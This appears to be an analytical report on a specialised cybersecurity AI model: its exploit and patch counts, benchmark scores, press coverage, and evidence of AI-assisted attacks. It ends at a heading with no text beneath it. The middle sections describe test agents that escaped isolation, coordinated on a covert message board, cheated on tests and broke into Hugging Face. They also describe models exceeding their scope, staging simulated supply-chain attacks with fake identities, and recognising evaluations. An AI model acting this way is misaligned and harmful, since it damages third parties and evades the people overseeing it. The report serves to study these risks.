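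The total of 948 is a reasonable measure of the model's skill, because other people's discussion of a flaw would have made it easier to exploit only if the model had seen that discussion, and OpenAI ran the search in an isolated environment. The count of 588 new flaws is a better measure of what Linux users gained, because developers were already dealing with the rest. On that count, each new flaw cost about $2,064.

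The 299 flaws under discussion on public mailing lists may have been the most urgent, since attackers can read those lists too. Because different people so often found the same flaws, the case for keeping a reported flaw secret for long is also weaker.

### Drafted, disclosed and accepted patches

A patch has to pass through several people before it protects anyone. OpenAI's agents drafted patches for all 948 flaws, and OpenAI disclosed 304 critical findings to the kernel's maintainers with candidate patches. ("Critical" here describes the findings and is unrelated to the Preparedness Framework.) By the end of the ten days, the main kernel code had fixes for 61 of the flaws, or 6%.

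The total of 61 includes fixes that developers made on their own, so OpenAI shouldn't be credited with all of them. Ten days is very little time for maintainers to deal with hundreds of reports, so it would be unfair to treat 6% as a failure. OpenAI's study has a section on how quickly maintainers were moving. The share has surely risen since.

The reports differ on how much checking OpenAI had done before disclosure. OpenNET writes that a person checked every exploit and every patch. Radar Digital writes that a person had to review each finding before it went to the maintainers, and that hundreds of fixes still depended on review. Radar Digital's account fits the other numbers better. If the 304 disclosed findings are all among the 948, OpenAI had yet to report 644, although developers already knew of some of those from other sources.

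OpenAI plans to deal with the remainder through a program it started in June with outside partners. OpenAI's *patch the planet* describes how an earlier search under that program worked. The system studied old CVEs, looked for similar mistakes in other code, removed duplicates and likely false alarms, and passed the strongest evidence to security engineers for "manual confirmation" one at a time. Trail of Bits, a security company that took part, found the models especially good at spotting variants of known flaws.

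A draft patch may not work, as 1Password's research on AI-written fixes showed. GPT-6 Cyber may do much better than the models in that research, but maintainers have to read and test each patch to find out.

After a fix is accepted, the companies and volunteers who package Linux for users still have to include it in their own versions, and administrators then have to install it. This leaves the same dangerous gap as in the print-program example.

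### The Firefox campaign

OpenAI reported 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox that Mozilla classified as high severity. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the announcement, GPT-6 Cyber produced evidence and a repeatable test for these and showed that 30 known issues were more serious than earlier reports had suggested. OpenAI also sent Mozilla suggested fixes, and EconoTimes reported two days after the release that Mozilla had begun distributing updates.

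News reports often put the 81 flaws in Firefox beside the 948 in Linux, but the two totals measure different things. OpenAI counted a Firefox flaw once a repeatable test showed it was real, which is roughly the stage at which it counted 1,724 flaws in Linux. The 948 are the Linux flaws for which the model also built a complete attack. The Firefox total includes only new, high-severity flaws, whereas 360 of the Linux flaws were already known. The totals therefore don't show that Linux has twelve times as many flaws as Firefox.

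Mozilla's advisory for Firefox 159 credits OpenAI with 41 of 167 bugs, about a quarter. At least 40 of OpenAI's 81 bugs are therefore missing from those credits.

Some of those are probably in Mozilla's advisories for other releases, such as *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026) and *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 160.0.1* (2026), which covers a small later update. Mozilla might also credit someone else who reported the same flaw first.

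The 41 may also include bugs that are not among the 81, because an advisory covers flaws of lower severity too. This one doesn't name the model that found them. OpenAI's researchers could use GPT-5.6-Cyber from August and Astra from early September, so they may have found some of the 41 with those models, or without a model's help. The advisory shows that OpenAI found dozens of real flaws, but not that it found them with GPT-6 Cyber.

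The Firefox result is more solid than the Linux one in one respect. Mozilla had fixed those 41 bugs and shipped the new version to users nine days before GPT-6 Cyber was released, so "found and fixed" is true for Firefox. Mozilla could move faster because it both writes Firefox and delivers the updates, which most people's browsers install automatically. The Linux kernel has many separate groups of maintainers, and other organizations deliver their work to users.

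### How the headlines compare with the facts

A fair headline about the Linux study could have been alarming or reassuring, since OpenAI's system both wrote exploits and drafted repairs. The more important question is whether a report distinguishes a drafted patch from one that maintainers have accepted:

| Report | Words of the headline | Treatment of the patches |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "A thousand fewer paths to root" | Title suggests closed paths; introduction refers to generated patches |
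| Fadilpašić, TechRadar | "found and patched" | Headline presents drafts as finished repairs |
| Kovacs, SecurityWeek | "Got Root" | Headline is about exploits only |
| Leong, HotHardware | "Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access" | "Found and fixed" in the opening, candidate patches further down |
| OpenNET | 948 flaws with confirmed root exploits (in Russian) | Agents wrote the patches and people checked them; no claim that maintainers accepted them |
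| Antipov, SecurityLab | "$1279 for each root" (in Russian) | Drafts kept separate from the 61 accepted fixes |
| Radar Digital | "948 root exploits" | Drafts kept separate from the 61 accepted fixes |

Some of the confusion began with OpenAI. The phrase "a thousand fewer paths" rounds up from 948 and describes what OpenAI hoped would happen, since a path to root closes only when a machine's owner installs the fix. The study's introduction uses a more careful phrase, "generated patches", which is accurate but easy to misread because "to patch" can mean either writing a fix or applying one. Fadilpašić's headline attributes the claim to OpenAI but changes the wording to "found and patched", which wrongly suggests that the fixes had been applied.

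Leong writes in the article's first sentence that OpenAI found and fixed nearly 1,000 flaws, and a photo caption repeats that the company "just patched" them. Two paragraphs later, Leong correctly describes "candidate patches for human review". Readers who finished the article could work out that the opening was wrong, but many people read only the opening.

Kovacs's headline sounds the most alarming, and it is accurate. The agents got root on Linux test machines through 948 flaws, but the headline omits that they started with an ordinary account. Leong's headline omits this too, and a nervous reader of either might imagine attacks over the internet. OpenNET was careful about both the exploits and the patches, so its mistake about the model's name is a little surprising.

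Radar Digital published the clearest English-language account, under a subheading about hundreds of fixes still waiting for review. Its headline mentions only the exploits and the cost, which is less comforting than TechRadar's version but more useful to Linux server administrators. An administrator who reads that OpenAI has already patched the flaws may see no reason to hurry with the next kernel update, or assume that the last one contained all the fixes.

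## Company tests and outside tests of the model's power and restraint

OpenAI chose the targets for its Linux and Firefox searches, so their results are hard to compare with anyone else's. Standard tests make comparison easier because they give several models the same problems. Some measure power, or how often a model breaks in, while others measure restraint, or how rarely it attacks something outside its assignment. GPT-6 Cyber clearly beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, on both, but it is doubtful whether it is more powerful than Astra.

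### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), the best-known test of power, uses 898 real vulnerabilities from 161 open-source projects, Chrome's V8 engine and the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and has to produce a working exploit. In the print-program example, producing the exploit is the week of work between the crash and the takeover.

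The model must prove it succeeded by retrieving a secret string, called a flag, which it can reach only by running code with privileges it shouldn't have. A second AI agent then reads the record and checks that the exploit used the assigned flaw, since an easier one nearby might also have worked. In May, with two hours for each task and standard defenses off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks (17%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120 (13%). Success rates fell substantially when the researchers turned the defenses on. Some of the authors work for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, but the academic authors designed the test.

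OpenAI's ExploitGym scores for the November launch were much higher: 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber, 42.4% for Astra with Daybreak Blue access and 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. The comparison with Astra is a little unfair, because with the same kind of access it refused every task in RemoteExploitBench. If it also refused some ExploitGym tasks, part of the 6.1-point gap reflects those refusals rather than a difference in skill.

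Scores from different launches are harder still to compare. In June, Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reported a score of 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber. In August, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than GPT-5.5-Cyber on ExploitGym, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026). Yet the November figure for GPT-5.6-Cyber is only 32.1%. All three can be true if OpenAI changed how it ran the test, for example by allowing less time or turning on more defenses. The 48.5% is therefore better compared with the other November scores than with June's.

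The marking may also have been too lenient. As of July, OpenAI's in-house version of ExploitGym checked whether a model had obtained the flag, but not whether it had used the assigned flaw to do so. In the Linux search, a tenth of the exploits in one early run had reached root through the wrong flaw. If OpenAI still marked ExploitGym this way in November, all three scores are probably somewhat too high.

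### How a test became a break-in

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how some OpenAI agents broke into another company while being tested on ExploitGym in July. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they could reach Artifactory, a service on OpenAI's network that supplied software packages.

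The trouble had started two months earlier, during training. On 12 May an agent left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file. Agents then used the service as a message board, and on 26 May one got Artifactory to contact the internet on its behalf. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled the next problem, an outage the agents caused on 4 July, did not realize the importance of what the team had seen. Security staff rebuilt Artifactory, which happened to erase the message board, and OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests.

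The agents had a new message board by 8 July. Those that were stuck on their tasks began to look for the answers on other companies' systems:

- **9 July:** An agent takes control of part of an application that a customer is running on Modal, a cloud company. It finds no answers there.
- **10 July:** An agent collects 14 Hugging Face credentials that were exposed on the public internet, and shares them.
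- **11 July:** Agents use two zero-days to steal further credentials and run commands on Hugging Face's servers.
- **12 July:** Agents have administrator-level access or its equivalent on several groups of Hugging Face machines.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses the attack. The software developer Simon Willison points out that the company did not yet know which model was behind it.
- **19 July:** An OpenAI security alert flags suspicious activity on its own network, where agents have gained control of a research cluster.
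- **21 July:** OpenAI publicly admits that the agents were its own.

The hardest tasks caused most of the trouble. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may have no solution. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already obtained the right flag by cheating, but some had read in the ExploitGym paper online that a flag alone was not enough, so they kept attacking Hugging Face to pass a check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't include.

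Some agents' written reasoning shows that they recognized the limits of the assignment. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized". A second hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems but did so after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part, and some took steps to stop the transfer of private data.

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the attack's speed and autonomy were new but its techniques were familiar. Defenders can therefore rely on familiar advice, such as isolating any machine that runs untrusted code. For a company considering using such an agent, the autonomy is more worrying, because nobody had asked for an attack on Hugging Face.

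OpenAI was running the agents with fewer safeguards than its customers get. It later found that ordinary ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found 19 cases of models exceeding their scope in a test it began on 25 July. According to OpenAI, two of these involved its GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another company's models.

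### The Honeypot test

After the breach, OpenAI built a test called ExploitGym Honeypot to measure whether a model would do something similar. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains the design. The testers took some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and hid a second flag in a nearby service that was not part of the assignment. One such service imitates an internal software registry and has a flaw much like one that the agents had exploited in Artifactory. Breaking into it takes about as much effort as an easier ExploitGym task. The model could therefore probably reach the forbidden flag, even though it will almost certainly fail the assigned task.

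In the September version, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the forbidden services in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting. Astra made no such attacks, solving the assigned task in 1.3% of runs and failing the rest without cheating. OpenAI had not trained Astra on honeypots like these, though it had penalized cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks.

For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI ran the test both with and without the safety instructions that it adds in normal use. Set beside Astra's result, the rates that Riley reported for the two cyber models work out like this:

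| Model | Safety instructions | Scope violations | Per 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No | 5.51% | 551 |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No | 0.07% | 7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | No | 0% | 0 |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Yes | 0% | 0 |

The fall from 551 to 7 is far too large to be luck, but the difference between 7 and 0 might be luck. OpenAI must have done at least 1,334 runs to get a rate of 0.07%, because one violation in fewer runs would round to 0.08% or more. If it did about that many with each model, GPT-6 Cyber broke the rules once and Astra never did, which is no basis for ranking them. If it did 10,000 runs with each, seven violations against none would be fairly good evidence that Astra is more restrained.

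The finding of zero violations with safety instructions needs the same caution. When a model commits no violations in *n* runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. That limit would be 22 per 10,000 after 1,334 clean runs, which is higher than the rate OpenAI measured without the instructions, and 3 per 10,000 after 10,000 clean runs. The instructions probably help, given how much OpenAI's normal set-up helped in its earlier experiments, but a count of zero isn't enough to establish how much.

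### The dispute over the violations

OpenAI would not describe the runs in which GPT-6 Cyber broke the rules. Customers would want to know what the model did, because a violation could range from breaking into the registry and stopping there to taking it over, copying confidential files and submitting the stolen flag.

OpenAI could presumably have described a few of GPT-6 Cyber's violations. It has published more embarrassing material, including the July agents' reasoning and four examples of Astra overstepping in simulated office work. In one example, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages. There are reasons to keep such details private, since a description might help someone provoke the same behavior, or end up in a later model's training data and spoil the test.

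Chris Hughes of Noma Security, which secures AI systems, objected that small violation rates matter at large scale. The Linux search covered 5,034 areas of code. If each had taken one run, OpenAI could have expected three or four violations at the Honeypot rate. A million runs at that rate would produce about 700.

Hughes's argument is a good one, and the July breach makes it stronger. Multiplying a rate by a number of runs assumes that each run goes wrong independently of the others, but in July one agent's discovery went onto the message board and other agents used it. One objection is that ordinary work is less tempting than the Honeypot, so the real rate should be lower. The small number of approved customers also limits the scale for now.

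It is also unclear how well a good Honeypot score predicts behavior elsewhere. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a different test, in which Astra faced difficult security challenges with internet access that seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the results of Astra's actions, so no real system was at risk. Astra sometimes tried to slip malicious code into open-source projects unrelated to the challenge, and created fake identities to win over their developers.

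It did this in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the assignment did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when the assignment more explicitly ruled it out. Clearer instructions made a large difference, as they may have for GPT-6 Cyber. But Astra attacked more often than Sol in AISI's simulations, the reverse of their order in the Honeypot test. AISI's results are for Astra, and GPT-6 Cyber may behave better after its extra training in staying within scope. Even so, AISI's results are a good reason not to treat 0.07% as a general measure of the model's restraint.

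Another difficulty, which Fouad Matin of OpenAI has discussed, is that models can recognize tests. They may then behave well only because they expect someone to be checking. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 50.6% of samples at the highest setting. Partly for that reason, Apollo said Astra's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

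A model that suspects it is being tested can also look worse than it is. Astra often considered that AISI's environment might be a simulation, and it may have attacked partly because it thought the targets were fake. AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected the results. This explanation offers little reassurance, because models from other companies have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before attacking outside their scope.

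OpenAI found that when Astra reasoned about the Honeypot test, it mostly considered whether the task was deliberately impossible, while Sol also considered how the honeypot worked. This suggests that Astra usually had not spotted the trap, which makes its clean record more believable. However, this evidence depends on Astra writing down what it notices, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning.

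### Irregular's comparison with Astra

Irregular gave GPT-6 Cyber and Astra 288 hacking challenges. GPT-6 Cyber, the specialist model, solved 90, while Astra, the general one, solved 96.

A gap of six challenges could easily be due to chance. Suppose the two models are equally good and each solves about 32% of such challenges. Luck would then typically shift the difference between their scores by about 3.9 percentage points (the standard error, √(0.32 × 0.68 × 2/288)). The actual gap is 2.1 points, roughly half a standard error. Luck would become an unlikely explanation only at about two standard errors, or 22 challenges.

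(This estimate treats the two scores as independent. If both models attempted the same challenges, the true standard error is probably smaller, but six would still be convincing only if the models had agreed on nearly all the others. Irregular found GPT-6 Cyber stronger on long tasks with many steps, so they probably disagreed on more than that.)

Irregular had measured a much larger improvement in September. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in the FrontierCyber test suite, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a gap of more than five standard errors. The big jump in hacking skill therefore came with Astra. The extra training made GPT-6 Cyber refuse less often and perhaps persist longer, but Irregular's totals show no further gain in overall skill. OpenAI's ExploitGym scores do show a gain, though Astra's refusals may account for some of it.

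Irregular works with OpenAI on these evaluations, so it is less independent than a customer or a rival would be. But its finding that OpenAI's new product is no better overall than the existing one does not favor OpenAI. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* explains that the FrontierCyber challenges use ordinary commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws, which makes them fairly realistic.

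Neither GPT-6 Cyber nor Astra solved any of the 15 hardest challenges or got past any target with all its defenses in place. Riley says those targets were in OpenAI's own set of challenges, but according to other coverage they were in Irregular's.

### Whether "Critical" fits

The failures on hardened targets seem to conflict with the Critical rating, which requires success against well-defended ones. OpenAI uses slightly looser wording in its system card for Astra than in its Preparedness Framework. In the card, it says Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step", but omits the framework's requirements that the exploits cover every level of severity and that the systems be critical.

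A model can meet either version without beating every target, since "many" systems doesn't mean all of them, and a fully hardened target is presumably tougher than a well-defended one. Fifteen challenges is also a small sample, and a model with an 18% chance of solving each one would fail all 15 about one time in twenty.

The bug hunts only partly support the rating. Firefox is well defended, but OpenAI's total for it counts proven flaws, not complete attacks, and only 21 of the Linux root exploits worked on Google's hardened system. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, provides more direct evidence. Zero Energy is a simulated network with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones and no planted way in. With its cyber safeguards off, Astra broke into the network without human help in every run it completed, while Sol failed every time.

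AISI tested Astra rather than GPT-6 Cyber, and it used a simulated network, not a working power station. But Irregular found the two models about equally skilled, so GPT-6 Cyber would probably do about as well. OpenAI was right to rate both models Critical, partly because rating them too low could do much more harm than rating them too high. An excessive rating would mean that OpenAI has spent money on unnecessary security and some defenders have waited longer for a useful tool. With too low a rating, OpenAI might have released a model that refuses very little, with weaker protection against theft and misuse.

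## What records of real attacks show

The rise in AI-assisted attacks began before GPT-6 Cyber went on sale. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) dates the rise to September, companies in Japan reported a surge of breaches in October, and the FBI has traced criminal use of one popular AI attack tool to August. Only a few testers had GPT-6 Cyber before November, so the "growing alarm" in Fortune's headline was about attacks with other models. The size of the rise is less clear because the most detailed count, from Japan, does not separate AI-assisted attacks from the rest.

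### Britain's "marked rise"

The NCSC, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) on 24 November. In it, three officials reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organizations in several sectors had told the agency that attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", which connect a language model to hacking tools and let it work through a break-in step by step, trying something else when a step fails. Developers originally designed such software for authorized attack tests, the kind of work Daybreak Red is for. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC named six frameworks and said ARTEX was getting the most attention. Attackers reportedly used ARTEX against the European Commission in October.

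So the NCSC's evidence comes at least partly from victims' reports, and it treats the frameworks as the sign that AI was involved. That is a reasonable way to classify an attack when investigators find traces of the software, but it would miss a criminal who asked a chatbot for one script and did the rest by hand. Neither Martin nor *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) gives a number of incidents, so "marked" could mean an increase of a third or a tenfold increase.

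The warning also seems slightly inconsistent with what British officials said earlier in the autumn. On 22 September, Martin wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. Experts still had not seen exploitation increase in step with the discovery of flaws, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Three weeks later, the NCSC said the rise had been under way since September.

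The agency may have needed until late November to see a trend in reports that arrived slowly. Or attackers may have switched to AI for break-ins they would have attempted anyway, in which case AI-assisted attacks could rise sharply while the total rose much less. Some growth in the total still seems likely. The NCSC said that attackers could now work faster and more persistently at low cost, and attackers who can do that will probably try more targets.

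The officials also noted that the frameworks are easy to detect because they probe everything a target has on the internet in quick succession, which helps defenders. If investigators notice these attacks more often than quieter human ones, AI's share of the known attacks will be larger than its share of all attacks. The NCSC warned that future frameworks might be stealthier, which would tend to make AI's share of the known attacks too low instead.

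### Japan's 830 reports

The Japanese figures are the best available, because companies must report breaches of personal data within three to five days of discovering them. The regulator's table, in the Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), covers breaches caused by unauthorized access. Dividing each total by the number of days gives the daily rate:

| Period in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Reports of breaches affecting over a million people |
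|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 22 |

Reports in October came in at about nine times the April-to-June average of 5.6 a day, and five times the September rate. Comparing October's 830 reports with the spring's monthly totals of under 200 understates the increase, because the 830 came in barely half a month.

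However, one attack can lead to several reports. When a contractor that handles a company's data suffers a breach, both may report it. Many companies also share the same cloud services, so one attack can affect many of them. On 13 November an attack on KARTE, an information distribution service run by the company Plaid, led to breaches affecting about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026), from the news agency Jiji. If each of them filed a report, that one attack would produce more reports than the 2,094 the regulator received between 1 April and 16 October.

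The KARTE attack came too late to affect the October figure, but smaller cases of the same kind may account for much of it. Jiji also cited a survey by MM Research Institute, a private firm, which found fewer than 10 breaches a month at providers of cloud services for businesses until the summer. The number began to rise sharply in October and reached 52 in November, out of 237 breaches of all kinds. The survey's total for a whole month is far below the regulator's for 16 days. The two bodies' figures cover different months and may define a case differently, but the gap is what one would expect if many companies were reporting the same attacks.

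More diligent reporting might explain part of the increase. The regulator sorts reports by the month it receives them, so a company that read about the October breaches, checked its records and found an intrusion from August would add to October's total. The figures are also preliminary, and in almost a quarter of the October reports the company did not yet know how many people's data had leaked. But the figures also miss some attacks, because the regulator leaves out government bodies and industries that report through other ministries, such as finance and telecommunications.

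The rise in very large breaches is stronger evidence that attacks increased. Companies reported seven breaches affecting over a million people from April through June, and 22 in the first 16 days of October. Companies are unlikely to have overlooked many breaches of that size in spring, although double reporting could inflate the October figure too. Attacks on Japanese companies very probably increased in October, but by less than the ninefold rise in reports.

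Companies that clean up after attacks provide some support for this. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, reported that some security firms could not keep up with the rise in attacks and cited AI as the cause, though others disagreed. These firms see attacks at first hand, but they also benefit from the impression that their services are scarce.

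The regulator's table has no category for AI. *Double Trouble* (2026), on the website Nippon.com, reported that many of the breaches "are thought to be engineered" with AI tools, but did not say who thought so or why. In a paper of 26 October, Japan's National Cybersecurity Office described the use of AI to research targets and break into them as only a possibility, according to ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026). The Japanese figures are therefore good evidence that breaches increased, but weak evidence that AI played a part.

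### How the FBI recognizes AI

The FBI has explained more about how it identifies AI. Its notice of 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), uses the US administration's current name for AI. The bureau wrote that attackers had been running AI-assisted campaigns against critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, with government and law enforcement among the targets. It drew on its own investigations and on reports from victims, and listed several signs that an AI agent is at work:

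- The attacker makes decisions faster than a person could.
- When a request fails, the attacker quickly changes it and tries again.
- The attacker puts newly discovered passwords or keys to use during the attack.
- In ARTEX attacks, the word "artex" may appear in file names or in the label that a program sends to identify itself to a website.

Speed alone is weak evidence, because ordinary hacking scripts have been faster than people for decades. The second sign is more convincing because a language model can read an error message and adjust its next attempt, whereas a simple script works through a fixed list. The word "artex" is the clearest sign but also the easiest to remove, and the FBI warned that attackers may change or fake these labels. The word also doesn't prove bad intent, since a security team may be using ARTEX on its own network.

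The bureau had given more details about ARTEX in an alert on 13 November. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, wrote that the tool can work with any large language model and was released on the code-sharing site GitHub in August. In some cases attackers went from choosing a target to having privileged access in under three hours. Greig also cited a Wall Street Journal report linking the tool to hacks in Japan, which makes it more plausible that AI was involved in at least some of those breaches.

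The alert reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) gives two examples with figures. Attackers stole personal information about some 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Others compromised a cloud backup service from the software company ConnectWise and tried to sign in to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. The second figure is a count of attempts, so it may considerably overstate the damage.

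These cases show that the threat is real, but not how common it is. In its December notice, the FBI named no victims and gave no count of incidents, according to ThreatRoundup's summary (2026). The closest thing to a count is the number of ARTEX control consoles that researchers have found exposed on the internet. The FBI reported over 1,600 in its November alert. ThreatRoundup relayed a later figure of 8,427 from June to 24 November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the tool's developer took down the original code on 8 October. The tool clearly spread after that, but some consoles belong to researchers and legitimate testers, and a single console may have been used for no attacks or for hundreds.

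News events can also make AI attacks seem more common than they are. The FBI issued its November alert during a run of serious outages, including failures of Microsoft 365 and several banks' services and a nationwide halt to US flights. On 17 November, Stanton pointed out in *What is ARTEX?* (2026) that officials had not linked any of the outages to ARTEX, cyberattacks or AI. A week later, Johnson wrote that some of the outages appeared to result partly from widespread patching of flaws that AI had found.

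### A zero-day that Google attributed to AI

In May 2026, Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported a zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI, the first such exploit it had identified. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the login check that follows a password, in a popular open-source administration tool. Google said the criminals had planned to use it on a large scale and that its discovery of the exploit may have prevented this.

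Google judged the script by its style. It contained long, textbook-like explanations and an invented severity score, which are common in text from language models and of little use to an attacker. This is fairly persuasive evidence that a model wrote the script. It is weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, as the headlines might suggest, because a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the code. A careful attacker could also delete the comments, so Google's method will tend to catch careless attackers.

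The case is an exception to the NCSC's finding that attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses. It came six months before GPT-6 Cyber's release, and Google did not believe the criminals had used its Gemini models.

### What "minus seven days" means

People who argue that defenders are running out of time often cite the **mean time to exploit**, the average time between the release of a patch for a flaw and the first known attack using that flaw. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of the Linux kernel, has shown slides giving this average as 63 days in 2018, 32 in 2020, 5 in 2024 and minus 7 in 2026.

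A negative number means that, on average, attackers started before the patch came out. Suppose attackers first exploit three flaws one, two and three days after their patches, a fourth five days before its patch, and a fifth 36 days before. The average is (1 + 2 + 3 − 5 − 36) / 5 = −7 days, even though attackers exploited three of the five flaws only after a fix was available. A few zero-days that went unnoticed for a long time can pull the average below zero, so "minus seven" does not mean that attackers typically have a week's head start.

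The figures come from Mandiant, a security company that Google owns, but the years in the slides do not match the periods Mandiant studied. Its average was 63 days for 2018 and 2019, 32 days for 2021 and 2022, and 5 days for 2023. The figure of minus 7 is from its *M-Trends* report for 2026, which covers attacks in 2025.

The dates weaken the case for blaming AI. Of the 70-day fall, 58 days had happened by 2023, when language models were still poor at hacking. The remaining 12 also came before ARTEX and OpenAI's first cyber model. Earlier models may have helped some attackers in 2025, but a trend this old must also have other causes, such as more professional criminal groups and perhaps more government spending on zero-days. Better detection might also have contributed. When investigators discover that attackers were using a flaw a month earlier than previously known, the average falls even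 though attackers have not become any faster.

The average also covers only the small minority of flaws that attackers are known to have used, and it reflects only the first attack on each. If criminals use an old flaw to break into a thousand unpatched companies a year later, the average doesn't change. Mandiant's figure is therefore compatible with the NCSC's view that the current wave relies on familiar weaknesses. A few skilled groups may be getting in before a patch is released, with far more attackers following long afterward.

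### Which flaws and which models attackers used

Most documented cases involve basic security failures. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *JADEPUFFER: The Emergence of Agentic AI in Ransomware Operations* describes an attack in which an AI agent carried out the extortion, which a criminal gang would normally do. The attack began with an exposed system whose owner had not applied an available patch. Umebayashi's (2026) *政府、相次ぐ情報漏えいで事業者に注意喚起 「基本的な対策が不十分」な事例を複数確認* reports that Japan's National Cybersecurity Office found several breaches in which companies appeared to have neglected basic protections. The NCSC said that good practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen.

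Good practice involves more than installing patches. The NCSC's examples include a forgotten key and an unprotected API. These are the organization's own mistakes, so no software maker will issue a fix. The FBI described AI agents linking several minor configuration errors to gain administrative control. An agent that can check an entire network makes each small mistake more dangerous, because the owner can no longer count on attackers giving up before they find it.

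The claim that none of the weaknesses are new is also somewhat ambiguous. Johnson described an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina. The attacker named the target and asked an AI agent to find a way in. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and used an SQL injection flaw, which lets an outsider send commands to a database through a website. Programmers have known about this type of flaw for decades, but the organization may not have known that its own website had one. The flaw could then be a zero-day in the strict sense, even though it is of an ordinary type. Finding it takes far less skill than finding a new flaw in Firefox.

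The attackers also seem to be using ordinary models. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike said attackers were getting good results from older open models such as DeepSeek, whose safeguards are easy to overcome. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, but Loui's account matches that of the NCSC, which blamed "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorized access to commercial models, so attackers are probably using some closed models too.

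None of these agencies or companies has publicly tied a criminal attack to GPT-6 Cyber. This is not strong evidence that criminals haven't used it, because ARTEX can run on almost any model and its traces show which framework was used, but not which model. The timing is more informative, since the attacks were already increasing before the release. OpenAI's approved-network rule should also make access to the model hard to resell. Evidence of a theft or a dishonest customer might still emerge, because a month is a short time to discover, investigate and publicly report a breach.

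In the known cases where restricted models attacked real companies, the models' own developers were running them. The best documented case is the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which used zero-days. Martin reported in September that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta had also reached real systems during security tests over the summer, and that in most cases, including OpenAI's, the models got in by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. Attackers who can get in the same way have little need for GPT-6 Cyber for now, but its skills would become more valuable to them if organizations fixed these easy mistakes.

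## The dispute over giving the model only to vetted defenders

OpenAI says it is keeping GPT-6 Cyber from the public to give approved defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers have a model as good. The benefit isn't obvious, because criminals have done a good deal of damage with ordinary AI models. Some critics think attackers will get past the approval process, and others think it shuts out the defenders who need the model most. Nearly all the companies in the dispute sell AI models or security services, and most of them argue for the arrangement they sell.

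### The head start

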